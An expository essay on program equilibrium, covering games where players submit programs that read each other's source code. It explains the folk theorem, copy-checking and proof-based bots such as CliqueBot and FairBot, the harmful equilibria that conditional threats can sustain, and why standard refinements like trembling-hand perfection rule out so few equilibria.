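# Refinements of Nash equilibrium for games in which players submit programs

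## Program games and why almost any outcome can be an equilibrium

In a program game, each player submits a computer program instead of choosing an action directly. Each program receives the source code of the others as input and outputs an action, possibly at random. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, suggest the model for AI agents whose code others can read, for smart contracts, and for institutions that work by transparent rules.

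A game consists of players, the actions available to each, and the payoff each player receives for every combination of actions. A payoff is a number that represents everything the player cares about. Players may randomise by using a mixed strategy, which is a probability distribution over actions, and they judge mixed strategies by their average payoff. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices, one per player, from which no player can gain by changing only its own choice. It is the standard test of whether a pattern of behaviour could hold among self-interested players.

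Any game of this kind can serve as the base game of a program game. The moves of the program game are programs, and its payoffs are the base-game payoffs for the actions those programs output. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the program game, meaning that no player gains by submitting a different program, given that the other programs will read the new one and may output different actions in response. This possible response is the main difference from the base game, where a player who switches actions leaves the other players' actions unchanged.

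Program games therefore have a very large set of equilibria, including some that are good for everyone and others that are terrible for everyone. When a game has too many equilibria, game theorists usually apply a refinement, a further condition that rules out some Nash equilibria as unreasonable. Which refinement suits program games is much less settled than why they have so many equilibria.

### Two programs that recognise each other

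The usual first example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the version that the researcher Caspar Oesterheld described in a podcast interview with Filan, in *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, each of two players either gives the other player 3 (Cooperate) or takes 1 for itself (Defect). The row player's payoff comes first in each cell:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
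| **Defect** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each player gets exactly 1 more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the other player does. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, and it gives each player 1, while mutual cooperation would give each of them 3.

Now suppose that the players submit programs, and that both submit this one:

> If the opponent's source code is identical to mine, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.

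When the two programs play each other, their texts match, so both cooperate and each player gets 3. If player 1 submits any other program, the texts differ, so player 2's program defects no matter what the new program does. Player 1 then gets 0 by cooperating, 1 by defecting and something in between by mixing. Any change of program therefore lowers player 1's payoff by at least 2. The same holds for player 2, so mutual cooperation is a program equilibrium.

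The argument for defection still holds in the base game, since a player would do better by defecting if the opponent's action stayed fixed. But a player can defect against the program above only by submitting a program with a different text, which causes the opponent's program to defect too.

A copy-checking program plays its assigned strategy if the opponent's source code exactly matches the expected text, and punishes the opponent otherwise. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this program is called CliqueBot.

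A program can check whether its opponent's text matches its own without storing a complete copy of itself, which would have to contain a copy of the copy, and so on without end. Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, showed how to do this with a program in two parts. The first part contains instructions to check that the opponent's program begins with the passage quoted in the second part, and that the rest is the same passage in quotation marks. The second part is that quotation, which is a copy of the first part. The program therefore stores a copy of only half of itself and can check both halves of the opponent's program against it. Howard printed a working version in BASIC.

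He also showed how the program, which he called MIRROR, would fare in a tournament. In his Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player 2 points and mutual defection gives each 1. If five copies of MIRROR and five programs that always defect each play every other entrant once, each defector scores 9 points and each MIRROR scores 13.

The idea has had several inventors. Howard credits K. G. Binmore with suggesting the study of players who have their own descriptions written on their foreheads as code numbers. Just before his article went to print, Howard discovered that R. P. McAfee had reached the same result in an unpublished 1984 paper, *Effective Computability in Economic Decisions*. Cooper and colleagues also credit Rubinstein, who discussed the setting in 1998. Tennenholtz (2004) introduced the name and the general theorem in *Program Equilibrium*, starting from John von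 Neumann's observation that a computer program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read.

### The folk theorem

Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma is the attractive special case. Tennenholtz proved something much broader, for which two more definitions are necessary.

The minimax value of a player is the lowest payoff to which the other players can hold it if it responds as well as possible. For player 1 in a two-player game, write u₁(a₁, s₂) for the average payoff when player 1 takes action a₁ and player 2 uses the mixed strategy s₂. Then player 1's minimax value is

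v₁ = min over s₂ of [ max over a₁ of u₁(a₁, s₂) ].

Player 1's minimax value, v₁, is the payoff player 1 gets when player 2 chooses the strategy s₂ that minimises player 1's payoff, given that player 1 will best respond. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, player 2 does the most harm by defecting, and player 1's best reply is also to defect, so v₁ = 1. A pair of payoffs is individually rational if it gives each player at least that player's minimax value, and feasible if some pair of independent mixed strategies produces it.

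**Theorem (Tennenholtz, two players).** A pair of payoffs results from some program equilibrium if and only if it is feasible and individually rational.

Tennenholtz states the theorem for any number of players, and his written proof covers the "if" half. With two players both halves are short.

*Every feasible and individually rational payoff pair has an equilibrium.* Take mixed strategies s₁ and s₂ that produce the desired payoffs. Let m₁ be a strategy with which player 1 holds player 2 down to v₂, and m₂ a strategy with which player 2 holds player 1 down to v₁. Both players submit the same text: "If the opponent's source code is identical to mine, play s₁ if I am player 1 and s₂ if I am player 2. Otherwise, play m₁ if I am player 1 and m₂ if I am player 2." Putting both roles into one text lets the players act differently while the check remains a plain comparison. If both submit it, they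 play s₁ and s₂. If player 1 submits anything else, player 2's program plays m₂, and player 1 gets at most v₁. By individual rationality, player 1 was already getting at least v₁, so player 1 does not gain by deviating. The same argument applies to player 2.

*Every equilibrium gives a feasible and individually rational pair.* Two programs that face each other output a pair of mixed strategies, so their payoffs are feasible. Suppose that player 1 nevertheless gets less than v₁. It cannot simply submit a best response to what player 2's program is now doing, because that program will read the new submission and may do something else. Player 1 needs a program that is safe against every reaction, and von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that one exists: in a finite two-player game, some mixed strategy earns player 1 at least v₁ on average against each action of player 2. Player 1 submits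 a program that ignores its input and plays this strategy. However harshly player 2's program reacts, player 1 now averages at least v₁, which is more than before. The original pair of programs was therefore not an equilibrium. ∎

Game theorists call this result a folk theorem, after a family of older results about repeated games. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011) explain the parallel in *Program equilibrium*. In a repeated game, players can sustain any outcome that gives each of them more than their minimax value, because they can punish a deviation in later rounds. A one-shot game has no later rounds, but programs can inspect each other before acting and so punish a deviation in the same round.

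Tennenholtz proves the theorem for a programming language without loops, because a program that never stops would leave the outcome undefined. He also assigns a very bad payoff to anyone who submits a malformed program. Fortnow (2008), in *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time*, later allowed general models of computation, with payoffs discounted by computation time.

A more substantial limit is that Tennenholtz's players randomise separately. Kalai, Kalai and colleagues illustrate this in *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* with two firms deciding whether to enter a market. A firm that enters alone gets 10 and the other gets 0. If both enter, they get 1 each, and if neither enters, they get nothing. If the firms could flip one coin to decide which of them enters, each would get 5 on average. When they randomise separately, the best symmetric arrangement is for each to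 enter with probability 5/9. Each then gets only 2 7/9 on average, because sometimes both enter and sometimes neither does.

Their remedy is a joint lottery. Each player submits a description of the lottery it wants, a random number between 0 and 1, and a fallback action drawn from its minimax strategy. If the descriptions match, the fractional part of the sum of the two numbers selects the outcome. Neither player can bias the draw, because adding any fixed number to a uniformly random one and keeping only the fractional part gives another uniformly random number. If the descriptions differ, the players take their fallback actions. This lets Kalai and colleagues reach every individually rational payoff pair that any joint lottery over outcomes can produce, so relaxing the restriction further enlarges the set of equilibria. It makes no difference in the Prisoner's Dilemma above, because each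 action there adds a fixed amount to each player's payoff, so only the separate probabilities matter.

### A lopsided deal and a ruinous one

In the interview with Filan, Oesterheld illustrates how much the theorem allows with an unequal bargain in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Player 1 cooperates 60 per cent of the time and player 2 always cooperates. Player 1 always receives 3 from player 2's cooperation and gains another 1 in the 40 per cent of cases when it defects, for an average of 3.4. Player 2 receives 3 in 60 per cent of cases, for an average of 1.8. Both averages exceed the minimax value of 1, so copy-checking programs can sustain this arrangement in equilibrium. Player 2 may find it unfair, but if it submits any other program, player 1 is certain to defect and player 2 earns at most 1.

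An equilibrium can favor player 1 even more. Player 2's payoff is three times the probability that player 1 cooperates, so it stays at or above 1 as long as that probability is at least one third. When the probability is exactly one third, player 1 averages about 3.67 and player 2 gets 1, the same as if both players always defected. No equilibrium has one player always cooperating while the other always defects, because the cooperator would get 0 and would do better by submitting a program that defects.

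In the Prisoner's Dilemma, at least, no program equilibrium leaves a player worse off than mutual defection. That comfort disappears once the players have a way to hurt each other. The Harm game adds a third action, Harm, which costs the player who takes it 1 and costs the other player 3:

| | Cooperate | Defect | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 | −3, 2 |
| **Defect** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 | −2, −1 |
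| **Harm** | 2, −3 | −1, −2 | −4, −4 |

Defect is still the best action whatever the other player does, and mutual defection, which gives each player 1, is still the only Nash equilibrium of the base game. Harm lowers the minimax value to −2, even though no sensible player would use it in the base game. A player who faces certain Harm does best by defecting, which gives −2, compared with −3 for cooperating and −4 for harming back.

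Now suppose both players submit a copy-checking program that plays Harm or Defect with equal probability if the opponent's source code is identical to its own, and plays Harm otherwise. Each of the four combinations of Defect and Harm then occurs a quarter of the time. The row player's payoffs are 1, −2, −1 and −4, an average of −1.5, and the column player's average is the same. Yet neither player can do better by switching programs alone. The obvious deviation, a program that always defects, makes the opponent play Harm for certain and yields −2.

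So both players average −1.5, whereas without programs each would have defected and received 1. Binding conditional plans have created an equilibrium that is worse for both players than the only one they had before. The probability of Harm need not be one half. If both play Harm with probability q and otherwise defect, each averages 1 − 5q, which is at least the punishment payoff of −2 for every q up to 0.6. Above 0.6, a player would prefer the punishment.

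### Outcomes, programs and punishments

A program equilibrium has several parts to which one might object, and the choice of part determines what a refinement removes.

The objection may be to the outcome. Requiring that no other outcome be better for both players rules out the Harm equilibrium and mutual defection. It does not rule out the 60 per cent bargain, because no outcome of the Prisoner's Dilemma gives player 1 more than 3.4 without giving player 2 less than 1.8. Anyone who wants to exclude that bargain has to appeal to something like fairness.

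The objection may instead be to the programs. Programs that cooperate only with exact copies of themselves are an obvious example, since one stray space is enough to make two otherwise identical programs punish each other. Rejecting these programs does not by itself exclude mutual cooperation, because a more robust program might sustain the same outcome. A refinement of this kind keeps an outcome if and only if some acceptable program sustains it.

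In the Harm game, copy-checking programs can sustain mutual cooperation by threatening either Harm, which leaves a deviator with at most −2, or Defect, which leaves a deviator with at most 1. Both are well below the 3 that each player gets from mutual cooperation. Suppose a refinement forbids Harm as a punishment, perhaps because it also hurts the punisher. Mutual cooperation survives, with Defect as the threat. The equilibrium at −1.5 does not, because a player who expects nothing worse than Defect can defect and get 1. Without Harm, punishment can hold a player down only to 1 rather than −2, so the refinement eliminates every outcome that gives either player less than 1.

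An equilibrium can easily meet one of these conditions and fail the other. Mutual defection is inefficient but needs no objectionable threat, while mutual cooperation backed by Harm is efficient but relies on the threat that the other condition forbids. Two proposals that remove the Harm equilibrium for different reasons may therefore have very different implications for other equilibria.

### Is the permissiveness a fault?

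Kalai and colleagues welcome the large set of equilibria. They start from a long-standing problem in game theory: its founders, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, assumed that players would reach efficient outcomes, but later work on Nash equilibrium showed that self-interested players often would not. Kalai and colleagues propose voluntary conditional commitments as a solution and want to establish how much they can achieve, so the more equilibria these commitments support, the better. They describe the potential of such commitments as "essentially unlimited". A shop makes a commitment of this kind when it promises to match any competitor's price, as does a litigant who hires a lawyer known to be reasonable with reasonable opponents and tough with everyone else.

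One can take the same attitude toward the bad equilibria. Players who can commit to conditional threats can also hold each other to very bad outcomes, and a theory that left this out would be inaccurate about what commitment makes possible.

Bastianello and Ismail (2021), in *Conditional strategy equilibrium*, study a close relative of the program game, in which each player submits a rule that maps the other players' actions to its own. For two players, they obtain a folk theorem much like Tennenholtz's. With four or more players, they find that every combination of actions can be an equilibrium, and they conclude that a stronger notion of equilibrium is needed. Theirs requires that no group of players could all gain by changing their rules together.

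Their four-player result assumes that everybody receives the worst payoff in the game when the submitted rules do not settle on a single outcome. The players can therefore ensure that any lone deviation leads to that payoff. They cannot do this in a two-player program game, because someone who submits a program that ignores its input always gets an action played and secures the minimax value. The objection therefore carries over to program games only in a weaker form, and it is more serious the lower the minimax value is. That value equals the mutual defection payoff in the Prisoner's Dilemma and is 3 below that level in the Harm game.

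Cooper and colleagues give a more basic reason for suspicion, which is that game theorists developed Nash equilibrium without mutual transparency in mind. To test for Nash equilibrium, we hold the other players' choices fixed and check whether one player could do better. In an ordinary game with simultaneous moves, each fixed choice is an action, but in a program game it is an entire plan of reactions, most of them to programs that nobody submits. The Harm equilibrium depends on the line "otherwise, play Harm", which never runs as long as both players keep to the equilibrium. Whether writing that line was sensible therefore doesn't affect their payoffs or the result of the test.

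Researchers have mostly worked around this problem without settling it. Van der Hoek and colleagues ask what other types of equilibrium one might consider, then turn to a different question, how programs could reason about one another. Oesterheld told Filan that nearly all papers prove Nash equilibrium and leave their other aims implicit. He said authors clearly want good, robust equilibria but do not usually include robustness in the solution concept. A game theorist who visited the poster for one of Oesterheld's papers found this omission strange.

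The permissive reading seems right but incomplete. The folk theorem correctly describes what two players could hold each other to if each already expects the other's exact program, but it gives no reason to expect one program over another. Kalai and colleagues concede that, in their construction, players need substantial coordination to reach anything but minimax play. They mention that players might fall back on a default, such as the arrangement with the highest total payoff.

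That concession weakens the case for the Harm equilibrium in particular. Two players who can agree on an identical text beforehand could as easily agree on one that gives them 3 each, and without such an agreement they are unlikely to choose the same odd program by chance. It is hard to see how they would reach this equilibrium unless somebody else imposed a template on both. Nash equilibrium does not account for this, which is a real defect if the aim is to predict what players will submit or to advise them. The 60 per cent bargain is harder to dismiss, because a stubborn negotiator who names a text and refuses to discuss any other might well obtain it.

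## Why dominance and small mistakes rule out so little

The Harm equilibrium depends on an instruction that never runs. We could try to rule it out by assuming that the instruction sometimes runs, because players occasionally submit the wrong program or cannot be sure what the other will submit. Several standard tests in game theory use this idea. They work well in ordinary games but rule out almost no equilibria in program games.

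### How the tests work in ordinary games

Suppose two players each choose Left or Right, and both get 1 if they both choose Left and 0 otherwise. Both choosing Right is a Nash equilibrium, because neither player can gain by switching alone. But Left *weakly dominates* Right, meaning that it gives a player at least as much as Right whatever the other player does, and more if the other player chooses Left. A player who thinks there is even a slight chance that the other will choose Left should therefore choose Left.

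Reinhard Selten built that slight chance into the definition of equilibrium in *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games* (1975). He wanted to rule out unreasonable plans for parts of a game that the players never reach, and "otherwise, play Harm" appears to be such a plan. In his model, each player intends one strategy but might "tremble", with a small probability of playing any of the others. As *Observable Perfect Equilibrium* (2022) defines it, an equilibrium is *trembling-hand perfect* if its strategies are best responses to every member of some sequence of trembling strategies in which the total probability of a mistake shrinks to zero. When both players intend Right but might tremble, Left is the better choice for each, so the equilibrium in which both play Right is not trembling-hand perfect. Anagnostides, Balcan and colleagues introduce the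 concept with a game of the same shape in *The Complexity of Equilibrium Refinements in Potential Games* (2025).

Dominance and small mistakes are closely linked. Blume and Meier (2019) note in *Perfect Quasi-Perfect Equilibrium* that in games where players choose their whole strategies at the outset, perfect equilibria use no weakly dominated strategies. But Selten's definition requires an equilibrium to withstand only one sequence of trembles, so anyone defending it may choose which mistakes are likely.

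John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced a related test in a 1973 paper on animal conflict. Let E(y, x) be the payoff of strategy y against strategy x. Strategy x is *evolutionarily stable* if, for every other strategy y, either E(x, x) > E(y, x), or the two are equal and E(x, y) > E(y, y). If a large population uses such a strategy and its members meet in random pairs, a small enough group of newcomers using y will earn less than the incumbents. Game theorists hoped that this test would help them choose among Nash equilibria but, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory*, they soon had several competing definitions of evolutionary stability.

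### Why copy-checking equilibria survive

If a copy-checking equilibrium gives each player more than their minimax value, and each program punishes by holding the opponent to that value, then the equilibrium is strict, meaning that any player who alone switches programs does worse. A player with equilibrium payoff u and minimax value v gets at most v after switching, and so loses at least u − v.

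Now let the opponent submit the expected program with probability 1 − δ and something else with probability δ. If the lowest payoff in the base game is m and the highest is M, a player who keeps to the equilibrium averages at least (1 − δ)u + δm. A player who changes program averages at most (1 − δ)v + δM. Keeping to the equilibrium is better whenever

δ < (u − v) / (u − v + M − m).

The right-hand side is positive, so the equilibrium program remains the best response to every small enough tremble, whichever programs the tremble involves. Selten's definition requires only one suitable sequence of trembles, and here every sequence works. This holds even though there are infinitely many programs to switch to, because switching to any of them lowers the player's payoff by at least u − v.

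In the Harm equilibrium, each player averages −1.5 and a deviator gets at most −2, a gap of 0.5. Payoffs range from −4 to 4, so the equilibrium survives any tremble with a total weight below 0.5/8.5, or 1/17. This limit is exact, because at 1/17 a player would be indifferent if the only possible mistake were a program that harms the equilibrium program and cooperates with a program that always defects. The same formula guarantees survival up to 1/3 for mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and up to 1/6 for the 60 per cent bargain, where the disadvantaged player has only 0.8 to lose. Equilibria that treat players better survive larger trembles, but Selten's definition requires only that an equilibrium survive some vanishing sequence of mistakes.

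Small trembles do not rule out the threat because the opponent reads it in the player's program. Suppose a player in the Harm equilibrium replaces "otherwise, play Harm" with "otherwise, play Defect". Defect always gives the player 2 more than Harm, so the edit raises the player's payoff by 2 whenever the opponent trembles to a program that acts the same way against both versions. But an opponent who does not tremble reads the edited program and responds with Harm, which lowers the player's payoff by 0.5. The gain has probability δ and the loss has probability 1 − δ, so the edit raises the player's expected payoff only if δ exceeds 1/5. In an ordinary sequential game, opponents do not read a player's plan, so the player can soften it for an unlikely event without provoking anyone beforehand.

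The Harm program is also evolutionarily stable, since it earns −1.5 against its own copies and no newcomer earns more than −2 against it. But the definition concerns only arbitrarily small groups of newcomers, and a larger group can still succeed. The most effective newcomers cooperate with their own copies and defect against the incumbents. They get 3 from each other and −2 from the incumbents, while the incumbents get −1 when they meet a newcomer. These newcomers earn more on average than the incumbents once they make up more than one ninth of the population.

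Evolutionary stability does remove some equilibria. In a population of DefectBots, programs that always defect, CliqueBot gets 1 from the incumbents, the same as they get from everyone, and 3 from other CliqueBots. DefectBot is therefore not evolutionarily stable, and neither is any other program in the Prisoner's Dilemma that defects against its own copies. Perversely, in the Harm game DefectBot fails the test even though its equilibrium gives each player 1, while the copy-checking program that gives each player −1.5 passes. Mutual defection also remains a possible outcome, because a program that defects against exact copies and harms everyone else gives its users 1 and any deviator at most −2, which makes the equilibrium strict.

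### No program dominates another

Equilibria that are not strict should be easier to remove. A player facing DefectBot can switch to any other program that defects against it and still get 1. In ordinary games, weak dominance often rules out one of the tied strategies, because another does better against some opponents and no worse against the rest.

Weak dominance rules out no program in the program game for the Prisoner's Dilemma. Let p and q be any two programs with different texts. Against an opponent that cooperates if it reads exactly p and defects otherwise, p gets at least 3 and q gets at most 1. An opponent that cooperates only with q reverses the ranking. Neither program therefore weakly dominates the other, even if they differ only by a comment. No mixture of other programs weakly dominates p either, because the opponent that cooperates only with p gives every such mixture at most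 1. For example, DefectBot does not weakly dominate CooperateBot, the program that always cooperates, even though Defect is better than Cooperate in the base game whatever the opponent does.

The same opponents ensure that every equilibrium survives trembles. Take any equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which player 1 submits p and player 2 submits r. Suppose that when player 2 makes a mistake, there is a 0.9 probability that it submits the program that cooperates only with p, and all other programs share the remaining 0.1. Replacing p gains player 1 nothing against r, because p is a best response to r. It lowers player 1's payoff by at least 2 against the program that cooperates only with p, and raises it by at most 4 against any other program. Per mistake, player 1 loses at least 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 and gains at most 0.1 × 4 = 0.4, so p is the unique best response however rare mistakes become.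 A tremble constructed the same way for player 1 makes player 2's program the unique best response too.

So trembling-hand perfection removes no equilibrium of this program game in which each player submits a single program, not even mutual defection by two DefectBots. The same argument works in the Harm game, using an opponent that cooperates with p and harms every other program. Kosoy (2015) recognised the difficulty for DefectBot in *Superrationality in arbitrary games*, and explains in a comment there that the usual trembling-hand condition is too weak because one can construct trembles that stabilise bad equilibria.

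### Obstacles to an optimal program

Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) ran into a similar problem in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* when they looked for an optimal program. They began with the most demanding definition, a program that does as well against each opponent as any program could. No such program exists, because for any candidate there is an opponent that cooperates with every program except that one. More generally, an opponent can reward or punish any feature of another program's code. Barasz and colleagues connect this with earlier impossibility results by Luca Anderlini and David Canning.

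An obvious reply is that such opponents react to trivial details, and that one should consider only programs that respond to behaviour. Barasz and colleagues examined one such class, called modal agents. A modal agent chooses its action solely according to what it can prove about how its opponent acts, both against the agent itself and against certain simpler programs. It must treat two opponents alike if they provably behave alike, even if their code differs, so CliqueBot is not a modal agent.

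This restriction rules out rewards for a particular program text, but it does not make dominance a useful criterion again. If two modal agents ever act differently against some modal agent, a third modal agent cooperates with one of them and defects against the other. TrollBot, for example, cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot, so it rewards them for letting DefectBot exploit them. Any workable notion of optimality therefore has to allow for third parties that punish a program for doing well against other opponents.

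Limited reasoning power creates a further problem. Barasz and colleagues describe a sequence of cooperative but increasingly slow-moving opponents, called WaitFairBots. Defecting against DefectBot is sensible, but any modal agent that does so will miss out on mutual cooperation with every WaitFairBot beyond some point in the sequence, however elaborate the agent's reasoning.

Restricting the class of programs can also exclude programs that would earn more. The proof-based FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof that the opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise defects. JustBot cooperates with any program that provably cooperates with FairBot. A program that cooperates only with FairBot's exact text can therefore defect against JustBot and still receive its cooperation. No modal agent can do this, because FairBot and JustBot behave identically and a modal agent has to treat them the same.

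Barasz and colleagues remark that TrollBot and JustBot are unlikely to arise naturally, and that a program can be good enough against the opponents it is likely to meet. They do not conclude that optimality is hopeless, but they leave open whether anyone can formalize this reasoning.

### Deciding which opponents count

One way to make it formal is to fix a list of programs. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, analyse eight programs for the Prisoner's Dilemma. These include DupocBot, which defects unless it finds a proof, within a length limit, that the opponent cooperates, and CupodBot, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that the opponent defects. In the outcomes they report, DupocBot does at least as well as CupodBot against all eight programs, and strictly better against both DupocBot and CupodBot. Within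 this list, DupocBot therefore weakly dominates CupodBot, so weak dominance again eliminates a program.

It would disappear again if somebody added a ninth program that cooperates with CupodBot's exact text and defects against everything else. Duclaux and colleagues discuss a similar program with the opposite behavior, CupodTrollBot, which cooperates with everything except CupodBot. They acknowledge that their results depend on the library and repeat the analysis with three other libraries.

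Glass (2026) defends this dependence on a list in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*. Players in Glass's tournament submit written strategies instead of programs. One player reads the other's strategy and either splits a sum of 60 equally or takes all of it, and a language model works out what each strategy requires. Six of the nine strategies are weakly dominated, including the one that always takes. A strategy that shares only with selective cooperators earns at least as much as always taking against all nine, and more against six.

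Everyone always taking is nevertheless a Nash equilibrium of the tournament. Glass argues that excluding it requires no special refinement, because a player who gives every strategy on the list some positive probability will never choose a weakly dominated one. This is right for a fixed list. Over all possible strategies, however, giving every opponent some probability excludes nothing by itself, because, as Glass points out, for any strategy there is another that recognises it exactly and responds accordingly. The result then depends on how much probability each opponent gets. The tournament rules also forbid secret handshakes, which excludes many troublesome opponents in advance. A fixed list is reasonable when players really do choose from a small set of strategies, but otherwise whoever compiles it largely decides which equilibria survive.

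Another approach keeps all the programs but assumes that players make a mistake less often the more it lowers their payoff. Roger Myerson's *proper equilibrium*, from 1978, requires the probability of a worse mistake to be a vanishingly small fraction of the probability of a better one. This rules out mutual defection by DefectBots, at least if players choose from a finite set of programs that includes CliqueBot. The tremble that protected DefectBot above put most of its weight on an opponent that cooperates with DefectBot, which earns 0 instead of 1. A player who submits CliqueBot by mistake still earns 1, because CliqueBot also defects against DefectBot. Under Myerson's condition, CliqueBot must therefore be a far more likely mistake, and a player who expects it does better with CliqueBot than with DefectBot.

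Kosoy proposed a similar condition, in which players choose each program with a probability proportional to the exponential of its payoff divided by a "temperature" that falls to zero. Kosoy believes that this too eliminates mutual DefectBots. But it keeps pairs of programs that cooperate with some fixed probability if they recognise each other and otherwise defect. If that probability is 1 per cent, each player in the Prisoner's Dilemma above averages 1.02, barely more than from mutual defection. Kosoy regards the survival of such pairs as a deficiency. Myerson's condition also keeps the Harm equilibrium, because a strict equilibrium withstands any distribution of small mistakes.

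Myerson's condition makes mistakes rarer the more they reduce a player's payoff, which is also a strange assumption about how people write programs. Suppose a player in the Harm equilibrium types one stray space. The two texts no longer match, so both programs play Harm and the player gets −4. A player who discards the design and submits DefectBot gets −2. The condition therefore requires the stray space to be far rarer than the complete change of program. That suits players who understand the equilibrium and occasionally choose something slightly worse, but not programmers who make slips.

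A more natural approach is to weight programs by how likely someone is to write them, whether because they are short, conventional or useful against many opponents. To rule out the Harm equilibrium, these weights would have to put substantial probability on other programs. If the only plausible alternative is DefectBot, a player should abandon the Harm program once the chance of meeting DefectBot exceeds 1/5. If the alternative is one particular version of CliqueBot, the threshold is 1/9. Doubts this large about what the other player will submit go beyond small mistakes, but they are reasonable when the players have not agreed on a text beforehand.

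## Programs that respond to behaviour instead of source text

Two people who write programs separately are unlikely to produce identical texts, even when they have the same idea. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an extra space in one of two CliqueBots makes both defect, so each player gets 1 instead of 3. Rearranging the instruction has the same effect. In the interview with Filan, Oesterheld imagines one program written to cooperate if the texts are equal and otherwise defect, and another written to defect if the texts are different and otherwise cooperate. Both programs express the same rule, but they defect against each other because their texts differ.

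According to van der Hoek and colleagues, Howard himself noted that adding spaces to a program would make it a different "type" of player. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, points out that adding a comment has the same effect, and that a program in C++ would defect against its counterpart in Python.

The players' loss from a mismatch depends on the punishment. With Defect, they lose only the gains from cooperating, but with Harm they end up worse off than they would have been without programs.

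A program can easily avoid some mismatches by ignoring spaces and comments, or by carrying a list of texts that it accepts. But Barasz and colleagues object that a list fixes the set of cooperators in advance, so the players have to do all the reasoning about whom to trust before they submit their programs. Two players with different lists can also still fail to cooperate. If a program loosens the comparison further, for instance by looking only for a particular line of code, other programs can include that line and defect anyway.

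### Treating like behaviour alike

A more promising idea is to ignore the text and respond to what the opponent's program does. Cooper and colleagues describe the aim as treating two programs the same if they act the same. To make this precise, write p(q) for the action that program p outputs after reading program q, or for the probabilities of its actions if it randomises. A program r treats like behaviour alike if, for any two programs p and p′,

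if p(q) = p′(q) for every program q, then r(p) = r(p′).

CliqueBot fails this test. If its text is A, a program with different text can store a copy of A and cooperate only with opponents whose text is A. Both programs cooperate with A and defect against everything else, so they behave identically. But CliqueBot cooperates with a copy of itself and defects against the other program.

The condition nevertheless does not solve the problem of the extra space. Let A be CliqueBot and B the version with the extra space. A cooperates with A, but B defects against A, so the two programs behave differently and the condition does not require other programs to treat them alike. Filan raised this objection with Oesterheld. A program can even satisfy the condition and reward correct spacing. For example, a program that runs its opponent against A and copies the result responds only to behaviour, yet it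 cooperates with A and defects against B.

We could narrow the condition so that r may consider only how its opponent acts against r itself:

if p(r) = p′(r), then r(p) = r(p′).

Any third program that meets this condition treats A and B alike, since both defect against it. The condition also prevents r from using information about how its opponent treats other programs. That information could be useful, but it is easy to fake. The forum post *A failed solution to open-source game theory* considers a program that tests its opponent by running it against CooperateBot. The opponent can read the code of whatever it faces, so it can detect the test, cooperate there and defect in the real game.

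Filan suggested building a definition in steps, starting with a simple program that counts as impartial and then requiring other programs to treat two opponents alike if they act alike towards impartial programs. Oesterheld replied that his paper with Cooper and Vincent Conitzer contains a recursive definition of simulation-based programs that partly addresses the problem, but he did not consider the right definition settled.

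Even with a satisfactory definition, a program would need a way to find out what its opponent does. It cannot check whether the opponent has the same behaviour as itself because, as van der Hoek and colleagues note, no algorithm can decide this for every pair of programs. The rule "cooperate if and only if the opponent cooperates" also does not always determine a single outcome. If both players use it, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both consistent with the rule. If one player uses it and the other cooperates if and only if its opponent defects, no outcome is consistent with both rules. A usable program therefore has to learn about its opponent by a procedure that terminates with a single answer.

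### Proving that the opponent cooperates

The proof-based FairBot cooperates only if it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates with it. The proofs use Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. Programs and proofs can be encoded as numbers, so arithmetic can express what a program does and which statements have proofs. FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, whose cooperation is trivial to prove, and defects against DefectBot.

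Two FairBots cooperate with each other. This is less obvious, because each cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other cooperates, so each proof seems to depend on the other. The result follows from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955.

**Löb's theorem.** Let S be a formal system that includes Peano arithmetic, and let □P be the statement that S has a proof of P. If S proves □P → P, then S proves P.

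The statement □P → P means that if P has a proof, then P is true. By Löb's theorem, S can prove this only for those P that it can also prove outright, even if everything S proves is true. For example, let P be the statement 0 = 1. If S is consistent, it does not prove P, so it cannot prove □P → P either, which means it cannot prove that 0 = 1 has no proof. S therefore cannot prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

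Barasz and colleagues use the theorem to show that two FairBots cooperate with each other, even if different authors wrote them. Let C₁ be the statement that FairBot₁ cooperates with FairBot₂, and C₂ the statement that FairBot₂ cooperates with FairBot₁.

1. FairBot₂ cooperates if C₁ has a proof, and FairBot₁ cooperates if C₂ has a proof. S can verify this from the code, so it proves □C₁ → C₂ and □C₂ → C₁.
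2. A proof of "C₁ and C₂" would yield a proof of each half. By step 1, both programs would then cooperate. S therefore proves □(C₁ and C₂) → (C₁ and C₂).
3. By Löb's theorem, S proves "C₁ and C₂".

So the proofs that the two programs search for exist, and both programs cooperate. Vladimir Slepnev first proved this in an unpublished draft. The argument uses the code only in step 1, to establish what each program does when it finds a proof, so spacing, the order of the conditions and the programming language make no difference. Barasz and colleagues show that the programs need not use the same axioms either. Two FairBots can cooperate when one assumes that Peano arithmetic is consistent and the other assumes that it is not, as long as both can prove every theorem of some shared system that is strong enough for the argument.

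Mutual cooperation between FairBots is also a program equilibrium. If the axioms prove only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. A player who faces FairBot therefore gets 3 if FairBot cooperates and at most 1 if FairBot defects, so no program can get more than 3 against it.

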